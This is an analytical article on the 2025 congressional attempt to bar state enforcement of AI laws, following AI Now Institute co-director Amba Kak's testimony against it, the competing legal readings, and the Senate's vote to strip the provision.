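# Amba Kak's defense of state AI laws against federal preemption

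## The proposed ban on state AI laws and Kak's role in the dispute

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states, counties and cities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Both sides called the ban the moratorium. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a US research institute that studies AI and concentrated corporate power, testified against it on 21 May, the day before the House vote. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July, but members of Congress and the White House have since tried other ways to override state AI laws.

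### What the House text barred

The moratorium was in section 43201(c) of the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, a bill mostly about taxes and spending. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, and existing ones would have remained law, but no state agency or attorney general could have enforced them until 2035.

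The proposed ban defined AI systems and automated decision systems broadly. An AI system was any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system was a computational process, built with machine learning, statistics or data analysis, whose score or recommendation materially influenced or replaced a human decision. That definition covered ordinary statistical formulas for calculating credit scores, which few people would call AI.

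The scope of the ban's wording is still disputed. *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability*, a 2026 report from the progressive advocacy group Center for American Progress Action, argues that "hardware" and "utility" covered data centers, so a city could not have set special water or power conditions for them. The National Conference of State Legislatures had given the same warning in May 2025. This reading stretches the definition a little, since a data center runs AI for its customers and only arguably operates by means of it. But the drafters exempted state laws that speed up zoning and permitting for AI, which makes little sense unless they had buildings in mind.

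That exemption was one of several. States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI. They could charge reasonable, cost-based fees that treated AI like comparable technology. They could also enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

The most important exception covered generally applicable laws, which govern conduct whatever the technology. A state could keep applying such a law to AI if the law imposed the same requirement, in the same manner, on other systems that do a comparable job. For example, a state could have gone on enforcing a ban on deceptive advertising, because the ban binds a company whether a copywriter or a chatbot wrote the advertisement. The Colorado AI Act, which singles out "high-risk" AI systems for special duties, would have failed the test. In *Policy analysis*, a commentary for the privacy professionals'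 association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan named it as the kind of law the moratorium seemed to target. Nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws by then, and most of these contained some rules that applied only to automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan expected those rules to become unenforceable while the rest of each privacy law survived, provided that a court found the parts separable.

Supporters thought the exception was generous. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, wrote that general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights law would all continue to apply to AI. Both had publicly urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, and Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), published by The Markup on 16 May, Kak accepted that one could reasonably read an exception as sparing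 state privacy law, but said "we can't count on the fact that courts will see it this way," given how sweeping the rest of the provision was.

The proposal's wording gives this doubt some support. It joined three conditions with "and": that a law's main purpose is to promote AI, that it imposes no special requirements on AI, and that any fee is reasonable. Read literally, a state law had to meet all three to escape the ban, and no general privacy law has the promotion of AI as its main purpose. A court might well have rejected that reading, because it would have left the words about generally applicable laws with almost no effect. Frazier and Thierer also point to a presumption that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless it clearly means to, though they concede that lawyers have debated whether the presumption holds where a statute expressly displaces state law.

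Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about AI bias in lending should avoid singling out AI and instead strengthen its discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems". But the moratorium also named automated decision systems. Such a law would therefore have regulated what states were barred from regulating, unless it also covered comparable systems outside the moratorium's definition, which left few of those. The exception would very probably have preserved fraud law, but its effect on other laws was uncertain enough to make Kak's caution reasonable.

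### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". As the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains, Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying so in a statute, or by implication. The moratorium would have preempted state law expressly.

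Congress also chooses how much room to leave the states. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states set stricter water standards than the federal one but not looser ones. Congress usually protects this power with a savings clause, which Duke University (2022) describes as preserving state laws with stricter requirements. A federal ceiling bars states from adding anything stricter than the national standard.

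Suppose Congress required every chatbot to tell people at the start of a conversation that they are talking to a machine, and one state also wanted an hourly reminder. If the federal rule is a floor, the state may require the reminder but may not excuse companies from the opening notice. If the federal rule is a ceiling, the state's requirement is void and only the opening notice is required.

With the moratorium instead of the federal rule, the state could not have enforced its reminder requirement, and Congress would not have required any notice. A company that lied about its chatbot might still have faced a fraud claim, but no AI law in force would have required it to disclose anything.

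The provision was unusual because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal ones. For this reason, the Center for American Progress (2025), in *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts*, denied that erasing state protections was preemption "in the traditional sense". Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, warned in its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) of a "regulatory vacuum" across several areas of technology policy. Zweifel-Keegan, who was not campaigning on either side, similarly argued that preemption ordinarily commits the federal government to some policy of its own, while a moratorium looked like the fallback for a Congress without one.

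The moratorium was unusual, but it had precedents. Frazier and Thierer classed it as ordinary express preemption and cited two laws from the 1990s. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 struck down state and local barriers to entering the telephone business, but it left a federal regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, in charge of the field. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from placing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, and it created no federal tax in their place. The tax law is the closer precedent, but it was much more limited. It covered a few kinds of tax and ran at first for three years, while the moratorium would have covered almost every kind of AI-specific regulation for ten.

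Frazier and Thierer also argued that no legal vacuum would open because existing law already applied to AI. They quoted Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency: "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." The quotation was well chosen, because Kak had advised the FTC on AI under Khan. Khan's statement is true, but it leaves open whether general law, which is mostly enforced after someone has been harmed, can substitute for rules that require testing or disclosure beforehand.

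### Eleven days in the House

The Energy and Commerce Committee published the text of the moratorium on 11 May 2025 as part of its share of the budget bill. The moratorium was attached to $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. According to the IAPP, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the committee, defended the ban as protection for that investment and argued that state AI laws could put American technological leadership at risk. Guthrie also wanted to end what critics of state AI laws call a patchwork, meaning different rules that a company must follow at the same time.

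Republicans paired the ban with a spending item to help it qualify for budget reconciliation, a Senate procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority when most contested bills need 60 votes. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to any provision in such a bill that has no effect on the budget, or whose effect is "merely incidental" to some other aim, and the provision's defenders then need 60 votes to keep it. The $500 million gave the ban's defenders a budgetary argument. In Zweifel-Keegan's rough reconstruction, the Commerce Department cannot modernize efficiently if a patchwork of state laws slows the spread of the products it means to buy. Zweifel-Keegan added that critics would find this contrived.

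The committee met on 13 May and sat through the night. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, its senior Democrat, moved to strike the moratorium and lost, 24 to 29. The committee then approved the communications portion of the bill, which contained the ban, by 29 to 24. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) records both votes. The news outlet The Markup reported 30 to 24, which matches the vote on the health portion. The committee had held no hearing on the moratorium beforehand, and the Center for American Progress complained about this. The same day, the committee announced a hearing on AI regulation for the following week, where Kak appeared.

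The Budget Committee rejected the bill on 16 May but approved it two days later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *On Favorably Reporting the One Big Beautiful Bill Act to the House* (2025) records the second vote as 17 for and 16 against, with four members voting "present" rather than taking a side. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to have the moratorium removed in the Rules Committee.

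Before the floor vote, Republicans revised the committee draft, which had covered any law "regulating" AI. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the revision added the longer wording about limiting and restricting, the reference to interstate commerce and the exception for criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and mattered for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material. The criminal exception was a real concession, but it did little for the disputed state laws that relied on civil enforcement, as consumer protection and privacy laws largely do.

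On 22 May the House passed the bill by 215 to 214, with one member voting present. House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) shows that every vote in favor came from a Republican, and that two Republicans joined all 212 voting Democrats against. Center for American Progress Action treats those 215 votes as votes to block state AI laws. They had that legal effect, but they are poor evidence of what members thought about AI, because the same vote also decided tax cuts and Medicaid, which took up nearly all the attention. Only committee members voted on the ban by itself, when they considered Pallone's amendment.

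### Kak's background and earlier position

Kak came to the dispute as a lawyer who had worked mostly on technology regulation. The AI Now Institute's biography lists a law degree from the National University of Juridical Sciences in India and two further degrees from Oxford. Kak advised India's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favor some traffic over other traffic, and worked as a global policy adviser at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Kak was then a senior adviser on AI at the FTC until 2022. Kak leads AI Now with Sarah Myers West, and an entry dated 15 October 2026 on the institute's *Press* page gives Kak's title as co-executive director.

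AI Now is not neutral. It has been independent since mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors, including what it calls "the tech industry we aim to hold accountable". Kak also served on New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team.

Kak's view of the states' role appeared in a Financial Times commentary before Kak testified. *US AI Laws Risk Becoming More 'European' Than Europe's* (2025), a notice from the technology policy think tank ITIF, lists the commentary under 15 May 2025. In the extract that the AI Now Institute reposted, Kak saw "incredible momentum" in the states to fill the space left by Washington's inaction. Kak said that states wanted to tackle the most harmful uses of AI and that, under current conditions, they were "the only people who can push this regulatory agenda forward".

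The part about Washington is hard to dispute. The Markup, drawing on Stanford's AI Index, reported that members of Congress proposed more than 220 AI bills in 2024 and that four passed, while states passed more than 130. The Center for American Progress counted no AI laws from the 2023–2024 Congress, presumably because it defined an AI law more strictly.

The word "momentum" needs qualification. By the same organization's account, most of the state laws were minor, and many promoted AI or funded training in it. States had passed only five broad AI governance laws for the private sector. Much of the activity Kak described was still in bills that might never pass, which also weakens the other side's argument that the patchwork of state laws is already a burden. Not every state official wanted states to regulate AI. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, had signed the Colorado AI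 Act in 2024, but a year later a spokesman told the IAPP that Polis generally supported a moratorium so that Congress could work out a "true 50-state solution".

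## Kak's case to the House and the replies to it

Kak was the only one of four witnesses to oppose the moratorium at a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on 21 May 2025. The full committee had approved the ban a week earlier, so the hearing came too late to shape the committee's text. The official transcript, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), shows that Adam Thierer of R Street wanted the ban to give innovators "breathing space". Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported it as a "timeout". Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst wanted a single national framework instead of differing state laws, but warned that having no guardrails could do "real societal harm".

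### From existing harms to the cost of a ban

Kak began with harms that AI had already caused. The gravest was the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando. Kak told the subcommittee that a chatbot made by Character.AI had "lured" the boy to suicide. Kak stated this as fact, but the headline of an Associated Press article in the same hearing record shows that it was an allegation in a lawsuit against the company.

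Kak's next example was fraud by voice cloning. A grandmother in Texas took a call from a voice that sounded exactly like her grandson's, asking for bail money, and a suspicious bank teller stepped in. Kak then described older systems that "aren't used by people but are used on them". One had cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas. Another had falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment insurance fraud. In the oral testimony, Kak presented both cases as established facts and named no source for the figures. Both concerned public benefits, so they are better evidence that governments' own algorithms need binding rules than that state governments can be trusted to use AI well.

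Kak said Congress had failed to regulate large technology companies for over a decade, and the same companies now dominated AI because they owned the computing resources it needs. States had meanwhile passed rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) and AI scams, and had required companies to tell people when AI affected their health care, schooling or employment. With few federal laws to rely on, she argued, a moratorium would "set the clock back" on these protections and block new ones.

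This conclusion depends on the claims that the state laws were narrow and useful and that the ban would have left a gap. The other side disputed both claims.

### States as laboratories

Defenders of state regulation often call the states laboratories. The image comes from *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a state license to sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" and try social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". He wanted judges to let Oklahoma's experiment run, but he did not question Congress's power to override one. His dissent therefore supports state experiments as good policy but gives states no legal defense against preemption.

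Kak made a similar argument at the hearing, though without the metaphor, that states try out ways of holding companies to account. Deepfakes were the best example. States had legislated on them well before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed two days before the hearing. The law requires platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images, real or fake, within two days of a victim's request. Thierer cited the same law, which the House had passed by 409 to 2, as proof that Congress could act. The states did go first, as Kak said, but the vote is also evidence that Congress is not permanently stuck.

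Kevin Frazier, Thierer's co-author on the moratorium, criticized the laboratory idea in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025). A company trains a large model over several months and cannot make a separate version for each state. If New York's rules change how it trains the model, users in Ohio, who have no vote in New York, get the changed model too. Frazier argues that the Constitution forbids states from projecting their laws beyond their borders in this way, but concedes that the source and limits of that prohibition are unsettled.

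Others made the same complaint without the constitutional claim. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told the libertarian magazine Reason, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". At a later House hearing, Thierer said the ideal fails when one or two large states set the standard for everyone (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). California then had almost 50 AI bills pending and New York over 130.

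The objection is strong against laws on how companies build large models, because such laws inevitably have effects outside the state that passes them. It is much weaker against laws on how people use AI. Nebraska, for example, passed a law in 2025 that bars reviewers of medical claims from denying care solely on the basis of an algorithm's output. An insurer can apply that rule only to its Nebraska patients. Most of the laws Kak defended govern the use of AI. But Kak also wanted developers to disclose what data they train on, and information disclosed to comply with one state's law is in practice available in every state.

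### Whether general law would have been enough

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's AI task force in 2024, denied that the ban would strip consumers of protection. He told critics to "read the freaking bill" and said states could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI, including laws on fraud and deceptive business practices. Thierer added that the Massachusetts attorney general had already said that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws applied to AI.

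Kak replied that people would then have to rely on lawsuits, which are expensive, slow and complicated, and start only after the harm is done. Some harm, as in the Setzer case, "can't be remedied after the fact". Kak also argued that if general rules worked, companies would not be releasing so many chatbots that exploit children. This argument is weaker, because slow enforcement of laws that already forbid such chatbots could also explain their spread.

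Some of Kak's examples supported Thierer's argument. Kak mentioned that the FTC had acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system kept misidentifying shoppers, and against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings too long. The agency needed no AI statute for either case. But it acted only after Rite Aid had misidentified the shoppers and Amazon had stored the recordings, which was Kak's point about timing.

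An exchange about New Orleans supported Kak's case. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, cited a Washington Post report that the city's police had secretly relied on a private company's facial recognition cameras, despite a 2022 city ordinance restricting facial recognition. Heather answered that the ordinance already prohibited this, so it looked like "an enforcement issue, not an AI issue". But the ordinance is itself a rule about AI, and the moratorium would probably have made it unenforceable, so Heather was relying on the kind of law that Kak feared losing.

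Thierer also misdescribed the exceptions when Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked whether states could still keep children safe. Thierer said they could, through technology-neutral laws, and cited the bill's words about removing legal impediments to AI as the moratorium's purpose. Those words were actually a condition a state law had to meet to be exempt from the ban.

Kak had warned before the hearing that courts might read the exceptions narrowly, and later legal analysis supports the worry. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found no court decision that settles what "generally applicable" means for AI. Bullock's example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids using any technology to copy a musician's voice without permission. The law does not single out AI, yet legislators plainly passed it because of AI. Bullock expected courts to disagree about such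 laws. Companies would therefore have waited years for answers, which undercuts Obernolte's argument that the moratorium would give them certainty.

### The patchwork and small companies

Obernolte rejected the charge that the ban was a gift to Big Tech, saying that large companies can cope with "a thousand different State laws" but "two innovators in a garage" cannot. Bhargava had founded a digital-assets company that struggled against larger competitors because it could not afford lawyers to check each state's rules. Bhargava also feared losing ground to China, and estimated that its models were 85 to 90 percent of the way to the best American ones.

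The mechanism is plausible, since a fixed legal cost weighs more on a small firm. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who opposed the ban, agreed that a patchwork of state laws is bad for businesses and consumers. *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating*, from New York University's CSMaP, also accepted that companies find uniform laws easier to follow, but called the moratorium "far worse than Congress's inaction".

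Nobody at the hearing could say how large the cost was. When Evans asked for data, Heather said there was none to offer on state laws and that it was too early for good estimates, but gave a figure of 330,000 euros for complying with one element of the European Union's AI Act. Thierer quoted a newspaper's statistic that European businesses spend 40 percent of their IT budgets on regulatory compliance. Neither number measures the cost of differences between American states' laws.

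Kak answered that small firms also buy AI, and that without state rules they would be exposed to "snake-oil salesmen" whose products do not work. Small developers build on models from large companies, which in Kak's account blame them when something goes wrong but withhold the information they need to find the cause. Disclosure rules for the large companies would help the small developers.

This is a good argument for disclosure, but it does not address Obernolte's point. A startup that benefits from knowing more about its supplier's model may still have to comply with 20 different state laws when it sells its own product. Kak and Bhargava were fairly close on disclosure. Bhargava told Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, that the government should require model cards (short documents on a model's purpose, limits and training data), as long as the requirement was minimal and federal.

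### Colorado's law

Heather said state bills, including Colorado's, echoed the EU AI Act. Colorado became the main example at the hearing because its 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, was the broadest any state had passed. It covered AI systems that make or substantially help make "consequential decisions" about things such as jobs, housing, insurance and health care. Developers of these systems and businesses using them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

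Suppose an employer in Denver with 200 staff buys software that ranks job applicants. The developer must give the employer documentation on the software's training data, known limits and risks of discrimination. The employer must run a risk management program, assess the software's impact every year and tell applicants it is using the software. If the employer rejects an applicant based on the software's ranking, it must give its reasons and let the applicant correct wrong data and appeal, with a human reviewing the appeal where feasible. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties.

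The law excused many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the risk program and the yearly assessment, but only when they used AI, not when they developed it. A two-person startup selling the software still had all of a developer's duties. Obernolte's garage innovators therefore had a real grievance in Colorado, while the small buyers Kak had in mind received the documentation and were spared most of the paperwork.

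Kak defended Colorado's law as baseline disclosure plus impact assessments that make firms check their claims, saying, "This isn't radical stuff, it is the stuff of common sense." Kak called the comparison with Europe "not grounded in fact" and later said that European and state laws had "nothing in common". That was too strong for Colorado's law, which, like the EU's, singles out high-risk systems and requires risk management and documentation. But the EU also makes developers show that a high-risk system conforms to its rules before they sell it, which Colorado did not, and Heather put the maximum European fine at 7 percent of a company's global annual sales. Kak's claim is much more accurate for the many state laws on deepfakes, which bear little resemblance to the EU's system.

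Governor Polis's criticism of the law he had signed made Kak's case harder to defend. Evans, who had voted against the law as a state legislator, read out Polis's warnings that it created a "complex compliance regime" and could harm an important industry. Thierer said the signing statement read more like a veto, and that state officials had later failed to settle basic terms such as "developer" and "consequential decision". Kak blamed the opposition on "an army of Big Tech lobbyists", while Thierer said that small and mid-sized entrepreneurs had fought the law hard, and both groups may well have opposed it.

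The dispute over Colorado's law continued through 2025. According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), the law's original sponsor proposed reducing the duties of businesses that use AI, but the parties failed to agree, and legislators postponed the law until June 2026. Heather had feared a wave of similar laws, but no other state enacted one in 2025, even though Congress did not act to prevent it. Virginia came closest, but its governor vetoed the bill.

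### What the bill counts show

Supporters of the moratorium repeatedly said that states had introduced over 1,000 AI bills in 2025. The figure was accurate, but few of the bills passed, and many would have imposed no duties on companies. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, counts anything related to AI, including study groups and budget items. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) points to a stricter tracker run by the IAPP, which includes only bills that apply generally and only to private organizations.

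| Count for 2025 | Introduced | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 144 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 |
| IAPP tracker in July, cited by the Consumer Federation of America | 56 | 6 |

Obernolte's "thousand different State laws" were therefore mostly bills. Only 28 of the 144 that MultiState counted as enacted placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Companies are also subject to laws from earlier years, and states enacted 99 AI-related laws in 2024, but the total is still far below a thousand.

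Kak also gave a wrong number, saying that about half of all proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) found 301 deepfake bills among the 1,080 introduced by then, or 28 percent. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* sorted the bills differently and found that the most common theme was governments' use of AI, with 223 bills.

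Kak's figure of half is close to the 46 percent of state AI laws *enacted* in 2025 that dealt with deepfakes. PYMNTS's *State-Level AI Legislation Balloons Amid Rise of Deepfakes* also reported in February 2024 that nearly half of 407 pending state bills dealt with them. Kak may have been repeating that older figure, but gave no source at the hearing.

The evidence is much stronger for the broader claim that state laws are targeted. MultiState's November analysis lists 26 new laws that impose duties on private developers or users of AI. It classes 21 of them as narrow, meaning they cover a particular profession, sector or product, such as companion chatbots. In the Future of Privacy Forum's report, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) also found that legislators had moved away from sweeping frameworks. The main exceptions are laws that California and New York enacted after Kak testified, which require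 developers of the most advanced models to write and share safety reports. These laws apply to few companies, but people in every state use the models they cover, so Frazier's objection applies fully to them.

### What Kak asked of Congress

Kak wanted federal AI regulation as well as state laws. When Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, asked about privacy, Kak called data privacy law "the foundation of AI regulation" and said "we need a Federal floor". Above all, this federal law would set terms for data minimization, the principle that a company should collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Kak expected the law to help competition too, because it would limit how far large companies could entrench themselves by buying up data.

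Kak also asked Congress for bright-line rules, which forbid a named practice outright. Deepfakes were the model, and Kak told Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, that similar abuses should come "off the market immediately". Kak wanted such rules for chatbots that foster emotional dependence, along with notices and periodic reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Bright-line rules are easy to enforce when the practice is easy to recognize, as a fake sexual image of a real person usually is. But a legislator would have to decide when an engaging chatbot starts to exploit dependence, and Kak did not offer a test. Colorado's law, which Kak also defended, instead requires "reasonable care" and impact assessments, which call for case-by-case judgment.

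Kak told the subcommittee that existing state measures should be "the floor, not the ceiling", meaning the least that the public should expect. Two days later, Hendrix (2025) published a joint statement by Kak and Myers West in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. That statement reverses the wording and calls the state rules "the ceiling". This is almost certainly a slip, because Kak and Myers West also complain in it that states are "just tinkering at the edges of the problem".

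Obernolte wanted a federal law as well, and hoped Congress would pass one within months. But he would have suspended state AI laws first, partly because he thought states attached to their own privacy laws had blocked a national privacy standard. Kak wanted the state AI laws to stay in force while Congress worked on a federal one.

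## How the Senate removed the ban

The Senate first turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Two Republican senators then agreed on a five-year version, but their deal collapsed in about a day. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

### From a ban to a funding condition

Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released the first Senate version on 5 June. According to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), this version dropped the House's direct ban and instead offered $500 million for AI infrastructure to states that paused their AI regulations. The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress had created in 2021, with more than $42 billion, to extend high-speed internet. A committee aide said the Byrd rule had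 prompted the change from a direct ban.

A direct ban overrides a state's laws without its consent, but under a funding condition a state can keep enforcing them by declining the money. Split equally among the 56 states and territories in the program, $500 million comes to about $9 million each, which California could easily have turned down. A condition on that money alone would have done little about the patchwork of state AI laws, because the states with the most AI rules had the most reason to refuse.

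Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that a revised text could apply the AI condition to all $42.45 billion, not just the new money. The text let the Commerce Department take back broadband money already committed to a state, and attach the condition when it committed the money again. It also stopped states from passing broadband money to internet providers until they certified that they were complying. Cantwell's example was Utah, which had $317 million in the program and a law requiring some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. On her reading, Utah could not have spent the $317 million while enforcing that law, even if it wanted none of the new money.

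Cruz denied this. A release from his office, *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* (Senate Commerce Committee), called the $500 million program "optional" and said it would not affect a participating state's technology-neutral laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the funding approach under the Byrd rule in late June. By then, the text called the moratorium a "temporary pause" (Axios, 2025).

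The wording of the later five-year version, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), partly supports each side. It applied the condition only to states that received some of the new $500 million, as Cruz said. But if such a state then enforced a barred AI law, the Commerce Department could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the wording did not limit this to the new money. A state that accepted a few million dollars would have put its whole broadband grant at risk. Cantwell also warned that the Commerce Secretary could force states to take the new money by rejecting their broadband plans. Nobody had the chance to test this prediction about how he would use his powers.

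### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the pause would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on an amendment that would shorten the pause from ten years to five and protect laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

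The amendment also fixed a flaw in the House text, so that a state law could escape the ban even if its main purpose was not to promote AI. But it left out the House's exception for criminal penalties, and it protected even the named kinds of law only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

That phrase undid much of the concession. Suppose a state required companion chatbots to show a suicide hotline number to any child who mentions self-harm. This would plainly be a child safety law, but its costs would fall almost entirely on AI companies, so a company could call the burden disproportionate. A coalition of more than 130 organizations likewise objected that many such laws "burden AI systems by design". Americans for Responsible Innovation thought even Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices, was at risk. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others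 Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a release from Cantwell's side, collects these statements.

Cantwell and the coalition both said states would have to prove that a law imposed no undue burden. The amendment did not settle who had the burden of proof, so courts would have had to decide that too. Some of Cantwell's other warnings went too far. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* lists a 1981 Arkansas law on automatic telephone dialing among those at risk. A machine that dials numbers and plays a recording does not easily fit the amendment's definition of an automated decision system, which required an output such as a score or a recommendation.

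Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, she called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most".

### The vote

The Senate was by then well into a "vote-a-rama", a long series of votes on amendments to the budget bill. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, Cruz told senators that the deal would have passed easily but "the other side backed out". He blamed China, liberal politicians and a union leader, among others. He then withdrew the compromise. He said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", so he suggested that the Senate strike the provision by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote.

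Blackburn had offered the amendment, number 2814, for herself and Cantwell. It struck section 40012, which contained the pause and the $500 million. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* also names Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, among the senators who offered it. Senators voted 99 to 1 for the amendment on roll call 363, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

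The Senate voted on the amendment from 4:09 to 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the log in Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Some sources date the vote to June, probably because the Senate had been sitting since the morning of 30 June and the Congressional Record prints the whole session under that date. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), for example, wrote in *The State of State AI Law* on 10 July that the vote had happened "last month".

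Insurance Journal (2025) described Tillis as voting to retain the ban. His vote had that effect, but it is weak evidence of his view of AI, because he also voted against adopting every other amendment that came to a roll call in those early hours, and then against the bill itself. The bill passed at noon without the ban, and President Trump signed it on 4 July.

### Kak's argument about time

Shortening the ban would not have satisfied Kak, who called its message "unconscionable on any timescale" in comments that the AI Now Institute reposted. After the vote, a news report paraphrased Kak as saying that ten years, or even five, would have been "eons". Drawing on a decade of social media, Kak argued that technology companies settle quickly on ways of making money, and that lawmakers then find it "difficult, maybe even impossible" to catch up.

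If business models settle within a few years, a five-year pause does nearly as much damage as a ten-year one. States could have passed laws during the pause and enforced them afterwards, but legislatures have little reason to fight over laws that nobody can enforce yet.

The history of social media supports the claim that catching up is difficult. Blackburn told the Senate that it "cannot legislate on emerging technology" and pointed out that it had still not passed an online privacy law. Dozens of state attorneys general were still suing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, alleging that it had designed its platforms to addict teenagers. But "impossible" is too strong, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act, though late, made platforms remove nonconsensual sexual images. The act left their business model alone, which Kak thought was the hardest part to change.

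The analogy has a weakness, because no federal moratorium stopped states from regulating social media. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields platforms from most liability for what users post, but states could still act on privacy and children's safety and were mostly slow to do so. Leaving states free therefore does not guarantee that they will regulate in time, though a ban seems unlikely to have made them act faster.

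Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, drew the opposite lesson from the internet's history and supported a pause. He told senators in May that he favored "giving the country time", as light regulation had done for early internet commerce (Fortune, 2025). The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) argued that a moratorium would bring consistency and let Congress develop a comprehensive national framework. Obernolte said nobody wanted the ban to last the full ten years.

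Much then depends on whether Congress would have used the pause to pass a federal law. The moratorium did not require one, and companies free of state AI rules would have had less reason to want one. The supporters' own precedent is discouraging. R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* recounts that Thierer proposed a moratorium in 2024 modeled on the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Congress kept extending that supposedly temporary tax ban and made it permanent in 2016. A tax ban doesn't need a federal replacement in the way a ban on safety rules might, but the case shows how easily Congress can renew a pause.

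Congress could also have let states legislate first, then overridden their laws if they caused trouble or once it had a federal law ready. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a blog post on the vote, notes that the ban would have stopped enforcement of laws already in force, and a later ban could have done the same. Companies would have paid to comply with the state laws in the meantime.

### Why the ban failed

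State officials of both parties opposed the provision. Forty attorneys general urged Congress to let states protect their residents, and so did 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. More than 260 state legislators signed a letter against the provision. The governors' letter probably had particular influence on Republican senators because it came from their own party. Blackburn's remarks on the Senate floor are some direct evidence that this pressure mattered. She said she regretted that the talks had not produced a compromise protecting governors, state legislators and attorneys general.

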